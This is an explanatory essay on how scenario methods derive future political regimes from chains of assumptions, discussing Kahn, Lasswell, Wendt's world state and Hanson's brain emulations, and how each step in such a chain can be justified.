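# How Scenario Methods Derive Future Political Regimes from Chains of Assumptions

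## What does it mean to derive a future regime from assumptions?

Scenario methods are systematic ways of describing the future from stated assumptions. American military analysts developed them in the 1950s, and companies and governments later used them for business planning, energy and climate policy. Writers can also start from assumptions about technology, incentives and institutions, and work out who would rule, and how, some decades from now. Writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often do this because machines able to do most human work might disrupt how people govern one another today.

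The idea of deriving a future regime from assumptions is far older than scenario methods. In Plato's account, rule by philosopher kings turns into timocracy (rule by men who prize honour), then oligarchy, then democracy, and finally despotism. Anyone who accepts this sequence and knows the present regime can name the next one. In *Political Regimes and Their Changes*, the political scientist Svend-Erik Skaaning credits Plato with originality but thinks the sequence has little direct bearing on how modern regimes develop.

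### Regimes, assumptions and links

A regime is a lasting arrangement of who holds final authority, over whom, by what means, and how others can replace the holders. Ganis's *Regime* notes that in ordinary speech the word often means a government the speaker dislikes, while in political science it means the rules that determine who gets the principal offices of the state and how publicly binding decisions are made. Skaaning's framework covers the character of the rulers, their access to power, and the vertical and horizontal limits on that power. Vertical limits are roughly what the people can hold rulers to, and horizontal limits are what courts or parliaments can stop. The definition used here covers the same ground and also fits arrangements unlike any present state.

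Under this definition, electing a new party does not change the regime, but ending elections does, even if the same person stays in office. The definition includes informal rules as well as written ones, as does Skaaning's definition, which Post-Communist Regimes' *Regime, State, Violence, and Coercion* adopts. A country's written constitution is therefore not enough to identify its regime.

An assumption is a claim that someone takes as given and reasons from. A chain of assumptions is an ordered series of such claims, called links, each of which should hold given the ones before it. For example, a country's constitution might limit the president to two terms. A commentator reasons that the president's party will win two-thirds of the seats at the next election, that it will use this majority to remove the term limit, and that the president will then win a third term and keep winning. This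 chain has three links and ends in a different regime, because the constitution no longer forces the president to leave office after two terms.

The second link concerns only what the party would do if it had the seats, so it may be sound even if the party loses the election. The commentator also assumes, without saying so, that the constitutional court will let the amendment stand, that the president wants to stay in office, and that the president's health will hold. Finding unstated assumptions like these is a large part of judging such a chain.

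### Projections, forecasts and scenarios

A projection carries a trend or a model forward under stated conditions, while a forecast states what the forecaster expects to happen. The same number can appear in either. In *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), which records the discussions of an American commission on the future, the oceanographer Roger Revelle recalled an official figure from 1935 that put the US population at 165 million by 1990. The man who organised the reports had pointed out that the figure would hold only if the low birth rates of the 1930s continued, but "everybody bought his prediction, paying no attention to the rider," mistaking a projection for a forecast. The population had already reached 190 million by 1965.

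At the same session, the sociologist Daniel Bell observed that demographers give high, middle and low figures, each based on different assumptions, and that someone must still judge which assumptions are the relevant ones. A projection becomes a forecast when the forecaster makes that judgement and endorses the chosen assumptions, but the forecast still depends on them. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, argues that all forecasts are conditional, since they rest on explicit and implicit assumptions and nobody has data from the future.

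"Scenario" is the hardest of the terms to define. Bishop, Hines and Collins, in *The current state of scenario development*, found more than two dozen definitions in the literature. Here the word means a described course of events that leads from the present to a future state, together with its assumptions. Some official usage is narrower. The glossary entry *Scenario*, from the European reporting body EFRAG, requires a coherent and internally consistent set of assumptions about the main driving forces, and adds that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts. However, many people who write scenarios do use them to make predictions.

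### Three purposes, and what would count against each

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how someone can reach a chosen target. It calls these scenarios predictive, explorative and normative, and divides each category in two. *The Field of Scenarios* (Goeminne and Mutombo) gives the question behind each of the six types. The last column below applies those questions to the country with the term limit, from the opposition's point of view.

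| Type | Question | In the term-limit case |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast (predictive) | What will happen if the most likely development unfolds? | Will the president still rule in ten years? |
| What-if (predictive) | What will happen if a specified event occurs? | If the party wins two-thirds of the seats, will the limit go? |
| External (explorative) | What can happen to factors outside our control? | What might the governing party and the army do over twenty years? |
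| Strategic (explorative) | What can happen if we act in a certain way? | What could follow if we boycott the election? |
| Preserving (normative) | How can we reach the target by adjusting the present situation? | How can we keep the limit with the courts we have? |
| Transforming (normative) | How can we reach the target when the present structure blocks the change? | How could we restore the limit if every court obeys the president? |

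A forecast that the president will still rule in ten years names an event and a date, so it fails if the president leaves after five. If the forecast gave a probability of 70 per cent, one miss proves little, and a fair verdict needs a record of many forecasts. A what-if scenario is harder to prove wrong, because events test it only if its condition is met. For example, a scenario might say that a party will change the constitution if it wins a two-thirds majority. The scenario is wrong if the party wins that majority and leaves the constitution alone, but it goes untested if the party falls short. Goeminne and Mutombo report that Börjeson and colleagues consider forecasts best suited to the short term, while uncertainty about outside factors is still modest, which is a problem for anyone predicting a political order several decades ahead.

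An explorative scenario is a claim only that something can happen, so the president's early retirement does not refute it. A critic has to show that some link could not have held, for instance because amendments need a referendum that the story leaves out, or that two parts of the story exclude each other. A critic can also fault a whole set of explorative scenarios for being too narrow, either because events fell outside it or because the scenarios hardly differ. Goeminne and Mutombo report the complaint that many supposedly alternative scenarios are "at best only marginally unconventional". Since events could not have refuted the claim that a story was possible, its author deserves little credit as a predictor if it comes true.

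People can dispute whether a normative scenario's target is worth having, and no event will settle that. They can also dispute whether the proposed route leads there. A step may need powers that nobody holds, or people may carry out the whole programme and still miss the target. If nobody attempts the programme, missing the target is not evidence against the route. Planners usually build transforming scenarios by backcasting, which means describing a future that meets the target and then asking what changes would be needed to reach it, typically over 25 to 50 years.

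Goeminne and Mutombo expect most real scenarios to be hybrids that combine the three ways of thinking to different degrees. Mixing them is reasonable in practice, but it lets an author present a scenario as a prediction and then call it an exploration if events contradict it. So it matters to settle at the start whether the author is claiming that a derived regime will, could, or should come about.

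### Possible, plausible, probable

"Possible" is the weakest of these words. Goeminne and Mutombo describe one scheme, by the French scholars Godet and Roubelat, in which possible scenarios include everything one can imagine and realizable scenarios are those that remain after accounting for constraints.

A "plausible" scenario must also have a believable route to its outcome. Herman Kahn, the analyst who did most to establish the scenario as a tool, wrote in the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* that a plausible scenario must start from some reasonable version of the present, and that its decision-makers must act throughout as analysts or policy-makers are likely to believe such people would act. This standard ties plausibility to what an audience already thinks. Wiek and colleagues, in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013), tie it to evidence instead. They call a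 scenario sufficiently plausible when it holds enough evidence to be considered "occurrable". I think the second standard is better for judging regimes, since an audience can find a story believable merely because it resembles the politics they grew up with.

Probability is a matter of degree, and a sequence of events can be plausible without being probable, or probable without being plausible. Kahn warned that history often produces sequences that observers would have called implausible beforehand, and sometimes still do afterwards: "a man who knew no history might not believe any."

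The opposite case, a story that is consistent but unlikely, matters more for derived regimes. A scenario is internally consistent if no part of it conflicts with the combined influence of the others, and many stories meet that condition. In the term-limit country, the party might win its two-thirds, split over the amendment, and choose a new candidate. That story is as consistent as the commentator's, but the two cannot both come true. If an analyst writes ten consistent stories and at most one can happen, their probabilities add up to at most one, so the average probability is at most one in ten. Adding links to a story cannot make it more likely, because the probability of the whole chain is the product of each link's probability given the links before it.

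Many scenario writers refuse to give probabilities. According to Millett, they argue that numbers imply a precision nobody has, that a "most likely" label distracts from unlikely futures that would matter greatly, and that teams can agree on what is plausible but rarely on how probable it is. Millett, who had worked on more than 100 scenario projects, mostly with a probabilistic method, replies that people do not treat scenarios equally even without numbers. Teams and executives favour the ones they find interesting, which tend to reflect wishful thinking and the firm's culture. He argues that having to give a number forces them to explain their judgement. His evidence comes from his own practice, and he had a probabilistic method to defend, but his point about hidden judgements also applies to politics. A writer who declines to say how likely a regime is may still leave readers with a strong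 impression of its likelihood.

### From Kahn to Shell

The refusal goes back to the beginnings of the field. The RAND Corporation, founded in 1946, did research under exclusive contract to the US Air Force. *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios* (Hughes, 2011) credits Kahn with bringing the word "scenario" to RAND from the film industry. In the 1950s Kahn laid out alternative paths to nuclear war with the Soviet Union to convince the Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes. He regarded these paths as hypothetical and saw no use in assigning them probabilities. He treated forecasting as a separate kind of work. In *The First Task*, Kahn, Brown and Martel present an image of the future and hope that their "forecast of the future may prove accurate".

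Kahn founded the Hudson Institute in 1961, and two corporate planners, Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of Royal Dutch Shell, came to him there. Millett recounts that Wilson's team wrote four futures for the American consumer market up to 1980 and assigned them intuitive probabilities, a practice Wilson later gave up. Wack's team wrote two futures for international oil up to 2000. It assigned no probabilities, because Wack wanted Shell's managers to stop relying on statistical forecasts and numbers would have made his stories look like more forecasts of that kind. The team's 1972 work made corporate scenario planning famous.

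Normative scenarios come partly from a separate French tradition. Gaston Berger founded a centre for the study of the future in 1957, and the movement that grew from it, La Prospective, entered French national planning in the 1960s. RAND's analysts had asked how the United States should respond to events outside its control. The French planners, as Hughes describes them, looked for points where a government could push events towards a future it wanted, and for pictures of that future attractive enough to win other people's support.

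### End states, paths and branches

Millett also holds that Wilson and Wack changed the meaning of "scenario". Kahn had used the word for a sequence of events, like the plot of a film, but they used it for a future state, regardless of the steps that led there. Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener had used a separate term, "image of the future", for a description of the final state. Bishop and colleagues now count both as scenarios, and distinguish end-state scenarios from chain scenarios, or "future histories".

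An author may describe only the end state, such as a regime in which a council of five holds final authority over a continent and nobody can remove its members. Readers can then assess whether the regime would be stable, but not whether the council could ever have come to power, because they have no steps to examine. Describing the path provides those steps, but it also gives the author many more chances to be wrong.

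Several paths may lead to the same regime, so refuting one link rules out one path but is weaker evidence against the regime than it may seem. The president in the example could escape the term limit through a court ruling, without an amendment or a two-thirds majority. The regime is therefore at least as probable as any single path to it. Describing one believable path still doesn't show how probable the regime is, because the paths to other regimes have not been counted.

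Paths also branch. Kahn valued long scenarios partly because they gave the analyst a feel for "the branching points dependent upon critical choices", which one could then explore more or less systematically. In the term-limit country, the path branches at the election, when the party votes on the amendment, and when the president decides whether to stand.

A writer can deal with such forks in two ways. The first is to choose one branch at every fork and follow it to a single future. This single-path scenario gives a definite answer, and the writer must justify each choice, for example by explaining why the party would hold together when parties with large majorities sometimes split. The second is to keep several branches open and describe a different future for each, stating the conditions under which it would follow. A writer who uses these conditional scenarios doesn't have to predict the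 party's vote, but must show that the vote is a fork worth basing scenarios on, that each future follows from its conditions, and that no important branch is missing.

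## How is a single predicted regime built, step by step?

Writers who predict a single regime mostly work through the same steps, though few of them set the steps out in order. For the country with the two-term limit, the procedure might run like this:

1. Fix the starting conditions and the horizon. The president is serving a second term, the courts are independent, the governing party leads the polls, and the writer wants to know who will rule in twenty years.
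2. Choose which forces will continue. Here the party's voters stay loyal, and the president's friends go on buying newspapers.
3. Ask what each actor does next. The party, the opposition, the court, the army and the president all have aims and means, and each acts with an eye to the others.
4. Take the branch that seems most likely. The party could split over abolishing the term limit, but the writer judges that it will hold together and drops the other story.
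5. Carry the new state forward. With the limit gone, the president has time to appoint most of the judges, so the writer must now ask what a court of the president's own choosing would do. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat.
6. Stop at an arrangement that sustains itself. By year fifteen, say, the judges, editors and generals all owe their posts to the president, and anyone who breaks ranks alone loses everything.
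7. Describe who holds authority. The president has final authority over the whole country and exercises it through appointments and a friendly press, and nobody can replace the president by legal means.

Step 4 can go wrong because choosing the more likely branch at every fork does not always lead to the most likely regime. Suppose the party has a 60 per cent chance of holding together and a 40 per cent chance of splitting. If it holds together, three regimes are equally likely to follow, and if it splits, only one can. A writer who assumes the party holds together will therefore predict a regime with a 20 per cent chance and miss one with a 40 per cent chance.

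In the earlier steps, the writer works out what people will do next. To end the scenario at step 6, the writer has to explain why nothing they do afterwards will change the arrangement much. The obvious gap in the example is what happens when the president dies. If the judges and generals would then fight over the succession, the scenario has only reached one person's rule, and any lasting regime would come later.

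### Lasswell's developmental construct

*The Garrison State* (1941), by the American political scientist Harold Lasswell, contains an early explicit version of the method. Lasswell considered whether the world was moving towards states in which "specialists on violence" would be the most powerful group. He called his picture of that future a "developmental construct".

Lasswell contrasted the developmental construct with what he called an "itemistic" procedure, in which an analyst takes separate items, such as population and production curves, and extends each by a stated rule. A developmental construct is a picture of a whole society. The analyst has to imagine it, but within limits set by trend curves, correlations and experimental results. Lasswell also wanted analysts to use everything else they had absorbed from history and current events, since he thought it unwise to discard experience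 just because nobody had codified it. This makes a construct richer than a set of curves but much harder to check, because two analysts with the same data can reach different pictures and have no rule for deciding which of them went wrong.

Lasswell reasoned from what the rulers of a military state would need, because by his account no such state had yet combined with modern technology, which left him no existing case to extrapolate from. Fighting power in a modern society depends on factories and on the morale of the people working in them, so soldiers who ruled such a society would have to learn management and public relations. He also argued that the regime would be stable. People raised on duty and sacrifice would feel guilty when they indulged themselves and would relieve the guilt by returning to discipline, so drifts away from the regime would be "self-correcting".

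He said much less about the route. He named some transitional forms, such as a state run by party propagandists or by party organisers, but left open which great power would become such a state first, whether violent revolution would be involved, and whether the result would be several such states or one ruling the world. Most of the article therefore belongs to step 7.

Lasswell called his construct "no dogmatic forecast" and said the outcome was not inevitable and might be less probable than some alternative. He thought a rational person would assign a probability to every alternative, though he published no figure for his own. He intended the construct to help scholars time their research. An anthropologist who expects small traditional societies to disappear should study them now, and a social scientist who thinks a garrison state probable has urgent reasons to find out which democratic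 values could survive in one.

A construct with that purpose can be useful even if it never comes true, for instance by prompting people to prevent what it describes. Lasswell is cautious about the construct as a whole but states some details with confidence. He writes that legislatures "will be done away with" and that "we may be sure" of how the rulers would react to rising comfort.

### Wendt's five stages

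Lasswell denied that his predicted future was inevitable, but Alexander Wendt argues that his is in *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003). Wendt, then a scholar of international relations at the University of Chicago, predicts a world state, meaning an organisation with a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He guesses that it will take 100 to 200 years, with a question mark after the figure, and says that his argument doesn't depend on the timing.

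The predicted world state would hold final authority over violence, while culture, economic life and local politics could stay local. National armies could survive and carry out enforcement on its behalf, and it could make binding decisions without a single leader. Wendt thinks a completed European Union, extended to the whole globe, would qualify.

Two forces drive the process. The first is the desire of people and groups for recognition, which means that others accept they have a standing that limits what may be done to them. The second is anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. Anarchy allows states to fight for recognition, but it also makes each state fear its neighbours and seek better weapons, so war grows more destructive over time.

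Wendt accepts the political scientist Daniel Deudney's argument that nuclear missiles have left states too fragile to protect their people separately, but he doesn't think fear of weapons would be enough to make states create a common authority. Nuclear powers can deter one another and live with a stand-off, as they did in the Cold War, and states that would all gain from a common authority may distrust each other too much to create one. Their identities therefore have to change, and Wendt argues that mutual recognition changes them by leading states to see themselves as members of one group. The stages below follow the growth of that recognition.

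| Stage | What states accept | What makes it unstable |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | Nothing: all others are enemies | Conquered peoples try to break away, while equal rivals wear each other out and agree to recognise one another |
| Society of states | Each other's sovereignty, though limited war remains legitimate | War becomes costlier, and people resist dying in it |
| World society | Peaceful settlement of disputes, and the standing of foreign individuals | Nobody has to help the victim of a rogue state |
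| Collective security | A duty to defend every member | Each state can still leave, rearm and withdraw its recognition |
| World state | An authority that enforces recognition | Nothing internal, according to Wendt |

The move from world society to collective security shows how he reasons. States A and B are at peace, and a third state, C, threatens only B. If C conquers B, A will have an enemy on a border that used to be safe, so A has a reason to defend B even though nobody is attacking A. States that see this will survive more often than states that don't, and the practice spreads.

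The final step is the hardest to defend because the strongest states have the most to lose from it. Wendt calls the great powers arguably the greatest hurdle. He argues that weaker states will keep pressing for enforceable recognition. As destructive weapons spread, weak states will be able to threaten strong ones, and smaller states may federate into new great powers. Eventually, he predicts, the great powers will lose more by holding out than by joining. This explains why pressure on them would grow, but they could still find a way to relieve it while giving up less, such as better defences or concessions that leave their sovereignty intact.

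Wendt presents the stages as problems that need solving and does not insist on their order. States could skip a stage or return to an earlier one. He argues that if the Axis powers had conquered the world in the Second World War, their subjects would either have broken away and restarted the process or have won recognition as equals, which would have produced a world state at once.

### Why the world state is supposed to last

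Wendt argues that a world state would be stable because its enforceable law would guarantee everyone equal standing, removing the grievance that undermined every earlier arrangement. The state could also use force to stop members from seceding, but his argument doesn't rest on this, since recognition extracted by force is worth little to anyone. People would still struggle over status, but within the law, as they do within countries today.

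Wendt considers several ways this process could fail. He argues that a despotic world state would be unstable because it would deny its subjects equal standing, so it could not be the end of the process. Nationalism has increased the number of states since 1945, but he counts this as progress towards a world state, because peoples who have won recognition can later consent to join something larger. He also argues that a world state could have an identity without outsiders, because its own members could recognise it and it could define itself against the violent past, as Germany does with the Nazi period.

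Much of the argument depends on the reply about despotism, which is only as strong as the claim that unequal orders always fail in the end. Wendt concedes that many have lasted a long time. He says they survived because people had too much to lose by revolting and were used to accepting their place, but both could also be true on a global scale.

Wendt also uses "inevitable" in a weaker sense than usual. He compares the process to the growth of an embryo, which ends in an adult unless disease or death intervenes. In his account, increasingly destructive weapons push states to unite, but those weapons could also destroy the states first.

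### Shannon's objection about agency

Constructivism, the school of international relations that Wendt helped to found, holds that people make and remake the identities and interests of states. In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, the political scientist Vaughn Shannon (2005) accuses him of abandoning this view by treating a world state as inevitable. In Wendt's account, people drive the process by struggling for recognition and granting it, but none of their choices can change the outcome. Shannon argues that a world state is possible but that history can also move backwards, and that calling a world state inevitable draws attention away from the conditions that might bring one about.

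In the exchange between Shannon and Wendt (2005), Wendt defends this way of thinking by arguing that it makes people aware of how their everyday actions do or don't contribute to the end state. He also argues that it gives them hope of a world state and supports the belief that collectives, like individuals, can decide their own fate. He had already argued in 2003 that people choose the route and remain responsible for how they live along the way.

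This answers the charge that choices would be pointless, but not Shannon's main objection. If collectives can decide their own fate, the world's states might decide to stop permanently at collective security. Wendt has to show that they could not keep to that decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* describes him as somewhat of an outlier in a field where almost nobody even favours a centralised world government with coercive powers.

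### Hanson's baseline

The economist Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* starts from a technology that lets people cheaply make "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. In the Scientific American interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson explains that making ems would require cheap computers, sufficiently detailed brain scans and good models of every kind of brain cell. He expects all three within roughly a century.

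Hanson assumes that ems are cheap, then applies standard science to one topic after another, using the results on some topics as assumptions for others. For example, if anyone can copy a good worker at little cost and employers compete, textbook economics implies that wages will fall towards the cost of running another copy. He then uses that result to work out how ems would live, and combines the answers into one consistent scenario. Where theory leaves a value open, he chooses either the most likely value or a simple one that makes further analysis easier. Only the first kind of choice is a prediction, so a reader who wants a forecast needs to distinguish between them.

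Hanson calls the result a baseline, and MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, reports that he sets it "modestly far" into the world after the transition to ems. He can therefore describe that world without first settling how it arose. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, at most a thousand people supply the original brains, and their copies form competing clans of billions or even trillions. The economy doubles at least once a month, compared with about every 15 years now. Two years of monthly doubling would make it nearly 17 million times larger.

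Hanson told Scientific American that the age of em will end when the economy changes again "to something new, I know not what". His method replaces step 6 with a description of one era rather than a final state.

A critic at Econlib (2016) objects that Hanson's whole analysis depends on which people get emulated, and that no standard academic theory covers this. Hanson expects most of the originals to come from among the world's most productive people. The critic expects buyers to copy the most robot-like people and treat them as slaves, and says at least 90 per cent of Hanson's details would then be wrong. That percentage is a rough personal judgement, but the assumption clearly matters for predicting the regime, because enslaved copies would answer to their owners, whatever theory predicts about competing clans.

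The baseline is a what-if scenario, so it can be tested only if cheap ems arrive. Hanson still thinks it is worth building, because he believes that the future matters more than the past and that earlier forecasters foresaw the social effects of disruptive technologies at least dimly. He counts the arrival of humans, farming and industry as the three most disruptive transitions in history, and thinks that if another on that scale occurs, brain emulation is a good guess for its source. Nobody knows which technology will come when, so he proposes writing scenarios for many of them, applying theory to each, and using betting markets to estimate how likely each technology is. This separates what follows from a technology from whether it will arrive. The plan would require many more book-length studies, since Hanson worked out only one scenario in this detail.

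### One path, or many paths to the same place

Two people can predict the same regime on different grounds. One might predict a world state from a story in which a regional nuclear war leads to a disarmament treaty, the treaty creates an inspectorate, and the inspectorate acquires an army. This is a path argument, and it fails if any link fails. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, also presents a sequence of dated events. Wendt, by contrast, argues that many paths converge on a world state, so he can still expect one if the war never happens or the treaty collapses.

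A calculation with invented numbers shows that the world converges on a world state only if that state never breaks up and the world cannot get stuck in any other arrangement. If separate states have a 5 per cent chance of becoming a world state in each decade, and a world state never breaks up, the chance that one exists is about 40 per cent after a century and about 92 per cent after five. This calculation does not depend on the order of events. If the world state also has a 5 per cent chance of breaking up in each decade, the chance that one exists settles at 50 per cent. It also settles at 50 per cent if world states never break up but separate states are equally likely to fall into another permanent arrangement, such as a division between two empires.

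So anyone who argues from convergence has to defend the claims that the predicted regime would be stable, that no rival arrangement would be equally stable, and that the chance of reaching the regime doesn't shrink to zero over time. Someone who argues from a path only has to defend the claim that the regime would arrive and last until the chosen horizon.

Wendt's predecessors disagree about stability in this sense. Kant expected development to stop at a peaceful federation of republics, and Hegel at a world of sovereign states that still go to war. The American theorist Kenneth Waltz held that states keep balancing against one another, so that anarchy reproduces itself. Wendt points out that Waltz's claim has the same form as his own, because both describe an equilibrium towards which the system tends. Which of them is right depends on whether the forces holding each arrangement in place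 are stronger than the forces breaking it up, and another century of diplomatic history would not settle that.

A long trend cannot settle it either. Wendt cites an estimate by the anthropologist Robert Carneiro that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, against about 200 today. That decline could stop at 200 or at five, and the number of states rose in the twentieth century as empires dissolved. The count also doesn't show whether the last remaining state would hold together. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on world-state futures, Albert, Harste and colleagues (2012) distinguish whether a world state is inevitable from whether it could be sustained.

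Early choices can also rule out later ones, which political scientists call path dependence. *The Paradox of Path Dependence*, an article from E-International Relations, argues that this makes theories like Wendt's flawed for predicting political institutions. The objection holds if an early choice can make permanent an arrangement that Wendt regards as a passing stage. For example, a federation might build up so many offices, treaties and loyalties around national sovereignty that it would be too difficult for any later generation to replace.

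Convergence also doesn't determine when the final regime will arrive. In the invented example, cutting the chance that a world state forms from 5 per cent to 1 per cent per decade leaves the ending unchanged, but lowers the chance of a world state within a century from about 40 per cent to under 10 per cent. Predicting which regime will exist in 2060 therefore requires an estimate of how quickly regimes change as well as an argument about which are stable.

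## What can justify each step in the chain?

Wendt supports his last step, to a world state, with an argument about what the great powers stand to lose. He could also have surveyed diplomats or extrapolated from the long decline in the number of independent political communities. These kinds of support can fail for different reasons, so readers need to know which kind a step has before deciding how much to trust it.

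### Seven kinds of support

A continuing trend supports a step in the chain only if whatever caused the trend is still at work, and the trend alone doesn't show whether it is. According to *State of the world 2023* (2024), 42 countries were becoming less democratic in 2023, and 19 of those declines had followed a period of democratization. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend in those 19 countries would have got the direction wrong.

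The apparent trend also depends on the measure. The same article puts the average level of democracy, weighted by population, back where it was in 1985. Yet on Polity, an older index, a record 61 per cent of countries were democracies in 2018. Both can be true because a decline in India affects a population-weighted average far more than a count of countries. A trend also doesn't establish where it will end. Panzano and Tomini observe that democratic decline has spread without an equal rise in democratic breakdowns.

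A causal mechanism explains how one state of affairs produces the next, so it can support a link to something that has never happened before. The usual mistake is to describe one mechanism and overlook another that pushes the other way. After an earthquake, volunteers organise and reporters ask why the buildings fell, which can weaken an authoritarian government's control. The government can also treat the volunteers and reporters as a threat and suppress them. Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues (2024) describe both routes in *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters*. A writer who described only one could make either outcome look natural. Listing more mechanisms doesn't make up for missing evidence either. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, a law-review essay, proposes three ways terrorism might weaken a democracy, but warns that people often assert the connection without robust theory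 or data.

Incentives show what an actor would gain by taking the next step. Bryan Rooney argues in *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict* that strong emergency powers give leaders a reason to invite crises, because a crisis lets them use those powers. But someone with a motive may lack the means, and other people have motives too, so an argument from incentives has to cover everyone who could block the step. In the term-limit country, the president wants a third term, and so do the friends who own newspapers, but several ministers have been waiting eight years for the president's job.

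Competitive selection can produce an outcome that nobody aims at, because those who do things differently lose and disappear. Wendt uses it to explain the spread of alliances, and Hanson uses it to explain falling wages among ems. Selection requires many competitors, real differences between them, and losers that disappear faster than conditions change. Small firms often meet those requirements, but states seldom do. There are only about 200 states, and conquest has eliminated very few since 1945, so a badly adapted regime can last for decades.

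Historical analogy shows that something has happened at least once in similar circumstances. It tends to fail because writers choose cases whose outcomes they already know. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a study of emergency powers covers South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, all stable democracies that later declined. These cases can show how emergencies contributed to the declines, but not how often emergencies end that way, because the sample excluded countries that declared one and stayed democratic.

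A writer can instead justify a step with a base rate, by collecting every case with the same starting conditions and counting the outcomes. A base rate shows roughly how common an outcome is, even when nobody understands the causes. Its weakness is that the writer must decide which cases are comparable. A base rate for coups depends on whether the count includes rich countries, failed attempts and the 1960s, and no past case resembles a state whose army no longer needs soldiers.

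Expert judgement can take in things that nobody has written down, which is why Lasswell wanted analysts to use it. It shows what informed people believe, and its value depends on how accurate such people have been on similar questions. Describing the present is a different skill from predicting. More than 3,000 country experts supply ratings to Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), the project behind many of the figures in this section, but someone who can judge whether last year's election was fair may have no special insight into the one after next. Experts can also share a blind spot. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning*, a 2002 book on testing plans, opens with a group of American officers in 1940 listing events that could lead to war. When one suggests a Japanese air attack on a naval base in Hawaii, the others dismiss it out of hand.

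### "Must", "will by default" and "could"

Links also differ in how much they claim.

| Wording | Claim | What would justify it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must | There are no exceptions | A definition, arithmetic or a physical limit | One exception |
| Will by default | It happens unless something stops it | A mechanism, and some idea of how often something stops it | Many cases in which nothing intervened and it still didn't happen |
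| Could | At least one route exists | One believable route | A demonstration that every route is closed |

Very few steps in a political chain can be stated with "must". One example is that a president must leave office one day, because everybody dies. Even Wendt, who calls a world state "inevitable", claims only that it will emerge by default, just as an embryo develops into an adult unless something interrupts it.

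The wording in a chain often shifts from possibility to certainty without the writer intending it. For example, a writer might say, "A bombing campaign could allow the president to rule by decree. Ruling by decree, the president will replace the senior judges. The new judges must then approve whatever the president does." The first sentence describes rule by decree as possible, and the second assumes it has happened. A writer can reasonably assume this to work out the consequences, but the result still holds only if the president does come to rule by decree. The third sentence omits that condition. The word "must" is also unjustified, because judges sometimes rule against the people who appointed them. In 1974, three of Richard Nixon's appointees joined the unanimous Supreme Court decision that made him hand over his tapes.

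A less noticeable error occurs when a writer drops an exception. For example, a writer says that the decrees will stay in force unless the constitutional court strikes them down, then two pages later assumes they are in force. One remedy is to rewrite every link to state its verb and exceptions explicitly. Lessonist's *Assumption-Based Planning by James A. Dewar A Tool for Reducing Avoidable Surprises* (2026), a blog summary of Dewar's book, recommends searching a plan for "will" and "must", because planners tend to use those words where they have stopped considering alternatives.

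### A worked link: powers taken in an emergency are kept

In many chains that end in one person's rule, the government takes extraordinary powers during a crisis, and the writer assumes it still has them ten years later.

The best-known mechanism is what the American economic historian Robert Higgs calls the ratchet. *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (Higgs 2009) describes it in five phases. In normal times, interest groups block each other's proposals and government grows slowly. When a crisis breaks out, frightened people demand that officials act, and officials turn to plans that opponents had previously blocked. Higgs's example is the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, mostly a collection of provisions that the Department of Justice had long wanted. In the third phase, the new programmes become established and people get used to them. Retrenchment follows, and then a new normality in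 which government is larger than it would have been on its old growth path.

Retrenchment stays incomplete because each programme now has officials who run it, legislators who oversee it and businesses that profit from it, and people fight harder to keep a benefit than to get it. An agency can also find a new mission. The American government set up the Emergency Fleet Corporation to build merchant ships for the First World War, and after the war the corporation turned itself into a state-owned shipping line. Court decisions made under pressure remain as precedents. Higgs thinks the change in public opinion matters most, because people who believe the government handled one crisis well will trust it with more next time.

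Higgs argues that governments keep some, but not all, of what they gain in an emergency. American military spending went from about 1 per cent of GDP in 1940 to over 40 per cent at the wartime peak, then fell below 5 per cent by 1948, still well above the 1940 level. Higgs also says that the ratchet depends on a public that looks to government first in an emergency, so a writer who applies it to another country or century has to show that people there would do the same.

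The ratchet is hard to measure because it requires a comparison with a path that government never took. The Independent Institute, introducing a later symposium on Higgs's work, reports that American federal employment rose from 1.9 million in 1950 to 3 million in 2024. The population more than doubled, so on this measure the federal government shrank relative to the country. Higgs would reply that headcount captures only part of what he means, which is a combination of size, scope and power. Even so, a larger state is not necessarily a different regime, since a government can keep a shipping line for decades and still lose elections.

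Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied something closer to regime change, and reported their first results in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). Looking at nearly all democracies from 1974 to 2016, they found 54 cases in V-Dem's ratings where democracy eroded substantially or broke down, and compared these with two sources on declared states of emergency. After controlling for factors such as economic development and inequality, they found that democracies were 59 per cent more likely to decline under a state of emergency. *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), a revised version covering sixty democracies, put the figure at 75 per cent. The size of the effect evidently depends a good deal on how researchers set up the comparison.

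These figures are relative, and they make the risk sound larger than it is. If a democracy had a 2 per cent chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year, a 75 per cent increase would make it 3.5 per cent, and no decline would start in the great majority of emergency years. Leaders who already intend to dismantle democracy may be quicker to declare emergencies, and a war or an uprising can damage democracy whether or not anyone declares an emergency. The study therefore can't show how much of the extra risk comes from the emergency powers themselves.

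Lührmann and Rooney also report that 86 per cent of the declines that coincided with an emergency ended in the collapse of democracy. Declines in general seem to end that way about as often. V-Dem's later data on episodes of regime change, which run to 2022, contain 65 declines that ended in breakdown and ten that the democracy survived, a breakdown rate of 87 per cent. The periods and definitions differ, so the match is only rough, but it gives little reason to think that an emergency makes a decline already under way more likely to end in collapse.

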